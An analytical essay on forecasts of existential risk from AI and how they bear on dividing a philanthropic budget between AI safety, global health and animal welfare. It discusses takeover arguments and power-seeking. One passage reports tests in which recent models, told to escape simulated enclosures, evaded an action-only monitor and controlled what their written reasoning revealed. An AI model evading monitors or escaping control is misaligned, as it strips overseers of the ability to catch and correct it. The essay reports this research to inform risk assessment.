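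*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives an example closer to catastrophe. The median biology or biosecurity expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several new abilities. One of these abilities was matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, existing models already matched the team. The experts' estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers adopted safeguards and the law required screening of synthetic DNA and RNA.

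Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* rates the combined forecast for 2025 as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The forecasters expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by about 2030, two decades before LEAP's median date for AGI.

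The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. So although the superforecasters underestimated AI the most, it doesn't follow that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. The forecasting record is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but nobody has a record of predicting what such AI would then do.

### Why people disagree so much

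In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, more than 150 times lower. Months of discussion produced little agreement.

People who disagree about existential risk from AI probably differ less in their values than in what they expect to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve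 and whether people could recover from its failures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument for near-certain doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so the resulting goals may match the intended ones only in situations like those in training. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the Earth's energy and matter, and no reason to leave enough for people. Failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

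This is a good reason to expect some mismatch between intended and actual goals, but a much weaker reason to be nearly certain that the mismatch would be fatal. The claim that humanity gets only one try also depends on AI going quickly from too weak to threaten us to too strong to stop. If it improves more gradually, developers can learn from smaller failures, although they may not act on what they learn.

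### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reach a less extreme estimate by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave humanity alone.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

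Each way of avoiding extinction from AI has its own difficulty. The money and talent going into AI make a scientific barrier to powerful systems less likely. A ban would need the agreement of rivals who each gain by continuing to develop AI. AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources, or over people's attempts to control them. Every method of oversight depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

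Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%*

If each of the four ways of avoiding destruction has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability of destruction is about 66 per cent, but if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is only 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues say that the chance of survival is 6,561 times higher in the second case, but that figure is the ratio between the chances of destruction. The chances of survival differ by a factor of about three. They think the difficulties rule out such strong optimism and make it reasonable to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, at any time in the next few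 thousand years, so their estimate is not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

The result also depends on how someone divides the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the danger into six steps, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur. Giving each step a 50 per cent chance yields a risk of 1.6 per cent. Listing steps to disaster makes safety look like the default, while listing ways to survive has the opposite effect. The calculation is most useful for locating a disagreement, since two people can compare the probabilities they give for a ban or for oversight.

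### Why the risk might be low

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence alone does not give a system power over the world, because people must also give it access to money, machines or weapons. People can limit that access, audit the system and build in fail-safes. The paper also argues that an AI that followed instructions in disastrously literal ways would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But a capable system might do small jobs well and still go wrong in a situation nobody tested. Competing companies may also grant access before they have good evidence of safety.

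Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps to achieve most goals. He accepts that power is useful in this way but points out that the danger requires a much stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this "catastrophic goal pursuit". As an illustration, he says that money helps with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

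An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without being dangerous. Examples of misalignment in training mostly involve simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

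Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, starts with the values an agent might assign to possible outcomes and swaps them among those outcomes. Being switched off leads to only one outcome and staying on leaves many open, so most of the swapped versions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that counting possible values is weak evidence of which values training will produce. For example, an ordinary person can help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of swapping the values of those options favour a crime, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one.

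In his second example, an agent has access to a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it can never leave once it enters. The same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. Either developers therefore have an easy way to make AI safe, or the argument is a poor guide to behaviour and the theorem is little evidence about whether AI would resist being switched off.

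These are strong objections to treating power-seeking as the default, but they don't show that the risk is small. A chatbot's answers about an imaginary case are weak evidence of what a later system would do when acting for itself. And one sufficiently powerful system with dangerous goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most systems had harmless goals.

Thorstad also concludes that doubts about the main arguments for existential risk from AI may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive priorities, since many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Thorstad does not estimate the risk or show that other causes come first.

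### Whether AI could improve itself without limit

The other leading argument for danger is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. For instance, sustaining growth in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. A process can also go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physics limits how small and efficient chips can be. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

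Suppose each improvement makes AI 10 per cent faster at research. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, the time between improvements grows by about 80 per cent at every step, and progress soon stalls. If each takes 5 per cent more research, the time shrinks by about 5 per cent at every step, and progress accelerates until another constraint limits it. The dispute is about which case is closer to the truth and how long it would last.

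In Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance that the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of first surpassing them at every task, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be within 30 years.

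Even if Thorstad is right, AI could be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues point out that companies might put millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, and that conflict with those systems could destroy humanity. But a slower rise would give people more time to respond and make it less likely that a single AI could take over before anyone noticed.

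### The record of late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

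In the spring, the median LEAP expert expected AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030. At that success rate, the best result in May was just over three hours. If that figure has doubled as fast as METR's, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

This counts against any claim that AI research has already hit steeply diminishing returns. It doesn't refute Thorstad's argument about the singularity, because spending on chips and staff has also grown very fast, and progress that depends on that growth could slow with it. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept METR's results, since they expect methods to improve faster than organisations adopt them. But AI developers can use a new model in their own research immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection against dangers that begin inside those companies.

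METR also examined a claim by the AI company Anthropic that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. At METR's rate of doubling, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so limited ability may not keep the risk low for long.

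Monitoring might compensate for this, but it is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

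These tests measure what models can do when researchers tell them to do it. They don't show whether a model would try to escape or take power without such instructions, so they don't answer Thorstad's question about goals. They do weaken the case for relying on oversight. In the calculation from *AI Survival Stories*, lowering the chance that oversight works from 50 to 25 per cent raises the risk of destruction from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. That is a reason to take near-term danger more seriously, but it is far from evidence that destruction is almost certain.

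### From surviving AI to lasting safety

The evidence about later centuries is much thinner. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 47 per cent of researchers given no deadline put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 10 per cent or more, compared with 41 per cent of those given a limit of 100 years. This small gap would suggest that researchers expect most of the danger from AI to come in the first century if both groups had thought carefully about the distant future. But it is poor evidence of their beliefs about the year 2300, because the narrower question about loss of control received higher estimates than the broader one. The questions also leave out other threats that might persist after AI arrives.

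LEAP's forecasts of the benefits of AI give little support to the idea of an early utopia. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, compared with 85 if it progresses slowly. Rapid progress would more than double growth in rich countries, to 5 per cent a year in 2050. Panellists expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case. These improvements would be large, but they fall far short of 1,400-year lives in a world free of serious danger.

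Experience can't establish lasting safety in time to guide anyone alive today. If humanity survives for *T* centuries at a constant risk, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3/*T* per century. Showing that it is below 0.01 per cent per century would therefore take 30,000 centuries of survival. Humanity's long history provides some evidence of this kind about asteroids and volcanoes, but none about a world with advanced AI. Tests of today's models can't make up for this missing evidence, because later risk also depends on systems, weapons and governments that don't exist yet.

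Any confidence about the long run therefore has to come from theory. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks add up. They grant that AI could help make other AI safer, but they expect new abilities to outpace safety measures from time to time, and think that enough of these episodes would eventually be fatal. Their argument fails if the risk falls quickly enough. If it were 5 per cent in one century and halved in each century after that, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Nobody has evidence showing whether the risk is more likely to keep recurring or to fall quickly enough.

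How humanity survives AI also affects how much risk remains afterward. The argument that aligned AI would end the danger assumes that extremely powerful AI exists and has suitable goals. If scientific barriers or a ban prevent such AI, it can't protect the world from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A ban would also have to hold for as long as the technology remained possible. If people survive only by catching dangerous systems in time, they will have to keep doing so.

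If each of the four ways has a 50 per cent chance, as before, the total chance of survival is about 94 per cent. Survival through AI with suitable goals accounts for only 12.5 percentage points of that, roughly one-seventh. In another of the paper's examples, for someone with more faith in alignment, it accounts for 36 points out of 78, a little under half. Even then, AI that leaves humanity alone might not protect it from other threats. So someone can be quite confident that humanity will survive the arrival of AI and still have little reason to expect the safe future that the largest estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk depend on.

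## How a change of forecast would change the division of a budget

Suppose a foundation can give $1 billion either to a project that reduces extinction risk or to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. The charity would save 200,000 lives. If the project lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth as much, each life would cost $125,000, and the charity would do 25 times as much good. The two would save the same number of lives if the project lowered the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so a donor has to guess whether a project would achieve more or less than that.

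### Adding future people

Counting future people moves the line by an amount that depends on the forecast. For the two-outcome forecast, the next table uses Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 100 trillion future lives. For the continuing-risk forecast, it uses a 20 per cent risk in every century and 10 billion lives per century. Gradual change has two rows, one with a steady population and a 1 per cent risk per century, and one with the low birth rates that Thorstad cites. Under the mixed-survival forecast, 100 trillion lives follow whether or not AI replaces humanity, so the loss depends on how good the AI successors' lives would be.

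| Assumption | Lives at stake | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 0.01 points | If it removes 0.0001 points | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8 billion | $1,250 | $125,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Two-outcome | 100 trillion | $0.10 | $10 | 1 in 500 million |
| Continuing-risk | 48 billion | $208 | $20,800 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Gradual-change, steady population | 1 trillion | $10 | $1,000 | 1 in 5 million |
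| Gradual-change, low birth rates | 33 billion | $303 | $30,300 | 1 in 165,000 |
| Mixed-survival, successors half as well off | 50 trillion | $0.20 | $20 | 1 in 250 million |
| Mixed-survival, successors equally well off | 8 billion | $1,250 | $125,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

If $1 billion removes 0.01 points, risk work beats the charity in every row. If it removes a hundredth of that, the charity wins in four of the seven rows, including three that count future people. The smaller effect is also more plausible under gradual change, because there is less risk from AI to remove. The table leaves out the charity's own long-run effects, which nobody knows how to estimate.

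### From a ranking to a division

These costs determine only where the first dollars should go, because returns diminish as a field grows. In a simple model, every doubling of a field's funding removes the same amount of risk, so an extra dollar does half as much good once the field is twice as large.

Suppose the field already has $1 billion, and extra money at that point reduces risk at a rate of 0.01 percentage points per $1 billion. For someone who counts only living people, the cost per life starts at $1,250 and rises to $5,000, the same as the charity's, when the field has $4 billion. A foundation with $10 billion should therefore put $3 billion into risk work and $7 billion into the charity, if the charity's costs stay the same. The next table shows how much of the $10 billion should go to risk work under each forecast. The figure for gradual change is based on the assumption that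 money achieves a hundredth as much.

| Forecast | Counting only people alive now | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| Two-outcome | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Continuing-risk | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Gradual-change | Nothing | $4 billion with a steady population, nothing with low birth rates |
| Mixed-survival | $3 billion | $10 billion if successors are half as well off, $3 billion if equally well off |

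The field's funding has grown enough for this to matter. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than 30 times what the only major foundation in the field spent each year when Greaves and MacAskill made their estimates. On the doubling assumption, an extra dollar would achieve about a thirtieth of what it did then. The fall may be smaller, because researchers now have capable systems to study and many more ideas to test. Still, an old estimate of cost-effectiveness probably overstates what a new donation will do.

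### Why more danger can leave less to do

A higher risk raises the value of risk work only if money can still change the outcome. Suppose a programme multiplies the odds of humanity's survival by 1.04. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, the programme adds about one percentage point. If the chance is 1 per cent, it adds only about 0.04 points, the same as when the chance is 99 per cent. People who are almost sure that humanity will survive and people who are almost sure that it won't should then value the programme about equally, and people who think the two outcomes are about equally likely should value it most.

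Greaves and MacAskill assumed instead that money removes a fixed share of the risk, so removing 1 per cent of a 99 per cent risk lowers it by about one percentage point. That fits a danger made up of many separate threats that people can deal with one at a time. The assumption about odds better fits a single hard problem, where partial progress makes little difference if the solution is far off.

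### How soon the money has to work

When powerful AI is expected to arrive affects which projects are worth funding. A programme for school students does little good if powerful AI is two years away, whereas detailed plans that use existing safety techniques could still help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the same assumption, the future would be 55 to 90 per cent more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2045 one, by which time authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

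If the dates are equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could remove at least 30 to 50 per cent more risk in that case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new organisations can't make good use of tens of billions of dollars so quickly. If the date is later, funders might also be able to pay for a lot of safety research by AI systems that people can still control. Work on making the future better probably achieves most if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

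*Timelines to what?* favours early dates more strongly. It treats work aimed at AI arriving before 2029 as three times as effective as work aimed at 2029 to 2036, and work aimed at later dates as a third as effective. With these multipliers, someone who gave the three periods chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent would give the earliest 64 per cent of the weight in their plans. But the multipliers come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, and the author warns that they could be totally wrong.

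Shorter timelines also favour spending a fixed fund faster. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model in which the best plan is to spend at most 3 per cent of the fund a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050. If the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5 per cent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year. However, *How important are accurate AI timelines* finds that small changes of opinion about timelines hardly alter the best schedule, especially for someone who starts out about equally confident in short and medium timelines. A donor therefore has little reason to redraw a budget after every new survey.

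### The paradox of doom

The impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe in *The Paradox of Doom* could also make people less willing to pay for prevention. Their model includes a family that cares about its descendants. If *M* is the annual chance of human extinction, *m* is each person's annual chance of dying from other causes and *b* is the birth rate, the family multiplies the value of each successive year by

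*(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)*

When births exactly replace deaths, extinction is the only remaining reason to discount the future. The annual discount factor becomes 1 − *M*, where *M* is the annual risk of extinction. With a 1 per cent risk, a benefit 30 years away counts for 74 per cent as much as a benefit now. With a 5 per cent risk, it counts for 21 per cent. A higher forecast of extinction risk therefore makes even an investment in later safety less attractive.

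Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe that a particular measure will work can support it and still lower their estimate of the risk. This seems to cover much of what a risk budget would pay for. The model also doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on prevention. In Thorstad's Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same however high the risk is, so impatience alone doesn't make prevention a bad investment.

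The size of the effect is uncertain too. In experiments that the paper cites, the average adult's discount rate is about 33 per cent a year, and one more percentage point would hardly change anyone's behaviour. It would matter more to a planner who uses the rate of about 5 per cent common in models of whole economies. Growiec and Prettner speculate that campaigners may do better to offer a remedy along with a warning.

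### Health and animals under the same forecasts

Forecasts about AI also change the value of the alternatives to reducing existential risk. Tristan Cook, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, distinguishes "fast" projects, such as pain relief, from "slow" ones, such as education or animal welfare laws, which keep producing benefits for years. Suppose a slow project produces one unit of good a year for 20 years, and a fast project with the same cost produces five units immediately. The slow project is four times as good if nothing interrupts it. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI makes it irrelevant, its expected benefit falls from 20 units to about 9. At 20 per cent a year, the benefit falls to just under 5, and the fast project is slightly better.

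An older Effective Altruism Forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, examined how AI forecasts affect the value of treating children for parasitic worms (deworming), which GiveWell values largely because it may raise their earnings as adults. GiveWell was discounting future benefits at 4 per cent a year. Raising the rate to 7 per cent to allow for AI would have made deworming about 45 per cent less cost-effective.

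If AI makes everyone rich, extra income from deworming will matter less, but a child saved from malaria by a bed net will still be alive to enjoy the prosperity. Only the chance of catastrophe should therefore count against bed nets. If a child would otherwise live another 60 years, certain extinction in ten years would reduce the years of life gained by saving that child from 60 to ten. A 10 per cent chance of extinction at that date would reduce the expected gain by only about 8 per cent. Moderate pessimism about AI is therefore a much better reason to stop funding deworming than to stop funding nets.

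The value of campaigns for farmed animals depends heavily on how long their victories last. An estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' animal welfare promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, suggest a schedule that accounts for AI and lowers the median to nine years. They don't strongly endorse the exact number, but they think it is unclear whether McDonald's would honour a pledge about eggs, or even exist, after AI had transformed the economy. They recommend ignoring any benefit after that point unless there is a specific reason to expect it to last.

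Delays at the start make this worse. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* points out that even a major corporate commitment can take years to help a particular animal. If a pledge took four years to come into force and lost its relevance nine years after it was made, animals would benefit for only five years.

Some donors might do better to wait. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* includes one contributor's argument that AGI could go well for humans and still leave animals suffering, and that donors who had saved could then have much more to give if their investments had grown quickly. The argument is good if donors expect to keep control of their money and find projects that work in a transformed world. Someone who expects extinction or universal abundance should spend sooner.

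### What organisations have done

In 2025, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours shifted its work further towards AGI after coming to think that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Its top priority stayed the same, as it had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it said it would put its proactive effort into AI, do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields, and keep its older material available. It called this a bet, which it might reconsider if it learned more about the path of AI or about its own effectiveness.

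Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on both AI safety and biosecurity. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total for 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI safety received about a third. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in part of 2026.

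Coefficient Giving's AI budget is growing partly because timelines to transformative AI have shortened. One of its teams plans for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, while others plan for a range of dates. Coefficient Giving says that staff time now limits what it can achieve more than money does. This suggests diminishing returns to extra funding, at least until it can hire more people.

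Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to spend on AI safety. The main reason, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), is that it expects more philanthropic money in future. It wants to fund cheap opportunities now and help charities grow before that money arrives. To spend more, it will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit.

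If AI goes well, the world could become rich enough to need less health aid, so a fixed health budget does more good if donors spend it sooner. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive sooner can therefore increase this year's spending on bed nets as well as on AI safety, although it may eventually reduce the total spent on nets.

These budgets are small compared with the largest one in global health. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, written before the increase for GiveWell, the Gates Foundation gave about 8.5 times as much each year as Coefficient Giving. Even a large shift by donors who follow AI forecasts would therefore change only a small part of global health spending.

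Few funders outside AI have explained how AI timelines affect their grants. Coefficient Giving says in its *Request for Proposals* that the vast majority of its own work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI, and it offers $10 million to $30 million for projects that are. In one of its scenarios, AI compresses decades of medical research into a few years. Clinical trials, regulators and distribution would then hold up progress more than a shortage of new drugs would, so spending on these areas now could do more good than spending on laboratory research.

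In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) makes a similar argument about alternatives to meat. If AI will soon solve the scientific problems, donors should pay more attention to laws that could keep the products off the market. Conrad, who makes grants in this field, compares funders' lack of preparation to their failure to plan for Donald Trump's return to office, which had about an even chance of happening and led to the closure of the American aid agency USAID. One reader asked why somebody who expected AGI so soon would stay in another field. Conrad had wondered the same thing, but thought that experienced grant-makers were often more useful in fields they already knew.

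### Unsure about both facts and morals

Many donors are unsure both which forecast is right and which moral view to accept. One response, described in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification*, is to divide resources among several "worldviews", each of which combines moral judgements with factual beliefs and a strategy. This keeps donors from allocating the whole budget according to a fanatical theory.

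But giving each forecast a separate budget can waste money. Suppose the foundation with $10 billion that counts only living people thinks $1 billion is equally likely to remove 0.01 points of risk or a hundredth of that. Averaged over the two forecasts, risk work starts at about $2,500 per life saved, and the foundation should give it about $1 billion before switching to the charity. If the foundation instead gave each forecast half the money, $3 billion of the optimistic forecast's half would go to risk work. By then, the averaged cost of saving a life would have risen to about $9,900, nearly twice the charity's cost. It is better to average over forecasts first and use separate budgets only for moral disagreements.

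*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) describes another weakness of fixed budgets. If each cause receives a set amount every year, the foundation will in effect value the causes differently from year to year. Suppose an extra $1 million would save 250 lives or spare a million hens from cages this year, and 150 lives or 1.5 million hens next year. Moving $1 million from hens to health this year, and the same amount back next year, would save 100 more lives and spare 500,000 more hens. Such trades could fix the problem, but according to Sempere, finding them would require better estimates and more comparison between causes.

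The organisation itself recognised a more basic objection to dividing a budget among worldviews when it was still called Open Philanthropy. With perfect information, it would probably find that some worldviews are much better guides to giving than others, so money given according to the rest does much less good. A donor who diversifies accepts that loss to avoid relying entirely on one worldview.

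Suppose the foundation allocates 50 per cent of its $10 billion according to the view that only living people count, 30 per cent according to the total view and 20 per cent according to a suffering-focused view. Under the two-outcome forecast, the total view's $3 billion goes to extinction risk, which brings funding for the field to $4 billion. At that level, the charity is the better option on the view that only living people count, so that view's $5 billion all goes to the charity. Under gradual change with low birth rates, the charity is the better option on the total view too. The change of forecast therefore moves $3 billion, whereas it would move the full $10 billion for a donor who is certain of the total view.

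In a **moral parliament**, the donor imagines delegates for each moral view, in proportion to its credibility, negotiating over the whole budget. Delegates for the suffering-focused view might support more spending on AI safety if part of it went to preventing conflict between AI systems, which delegates for the total view also value. Both groups could get more of what they value this way than from separate budgets.

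The result depends on the rules, however. Under simple majority voting, the delegates for living people and for reducing suffering would together hold 70 per cent of the seats and could leave the total view with nothing. Letting a randomly chosen delegate decide when talks fail would give every delegate a reason to compromise, but a donor who disliked gambling might reject that rule. And since the donor only imagines the negotiations, they could easily end in agreement on whatever the donor already wanted to fund.
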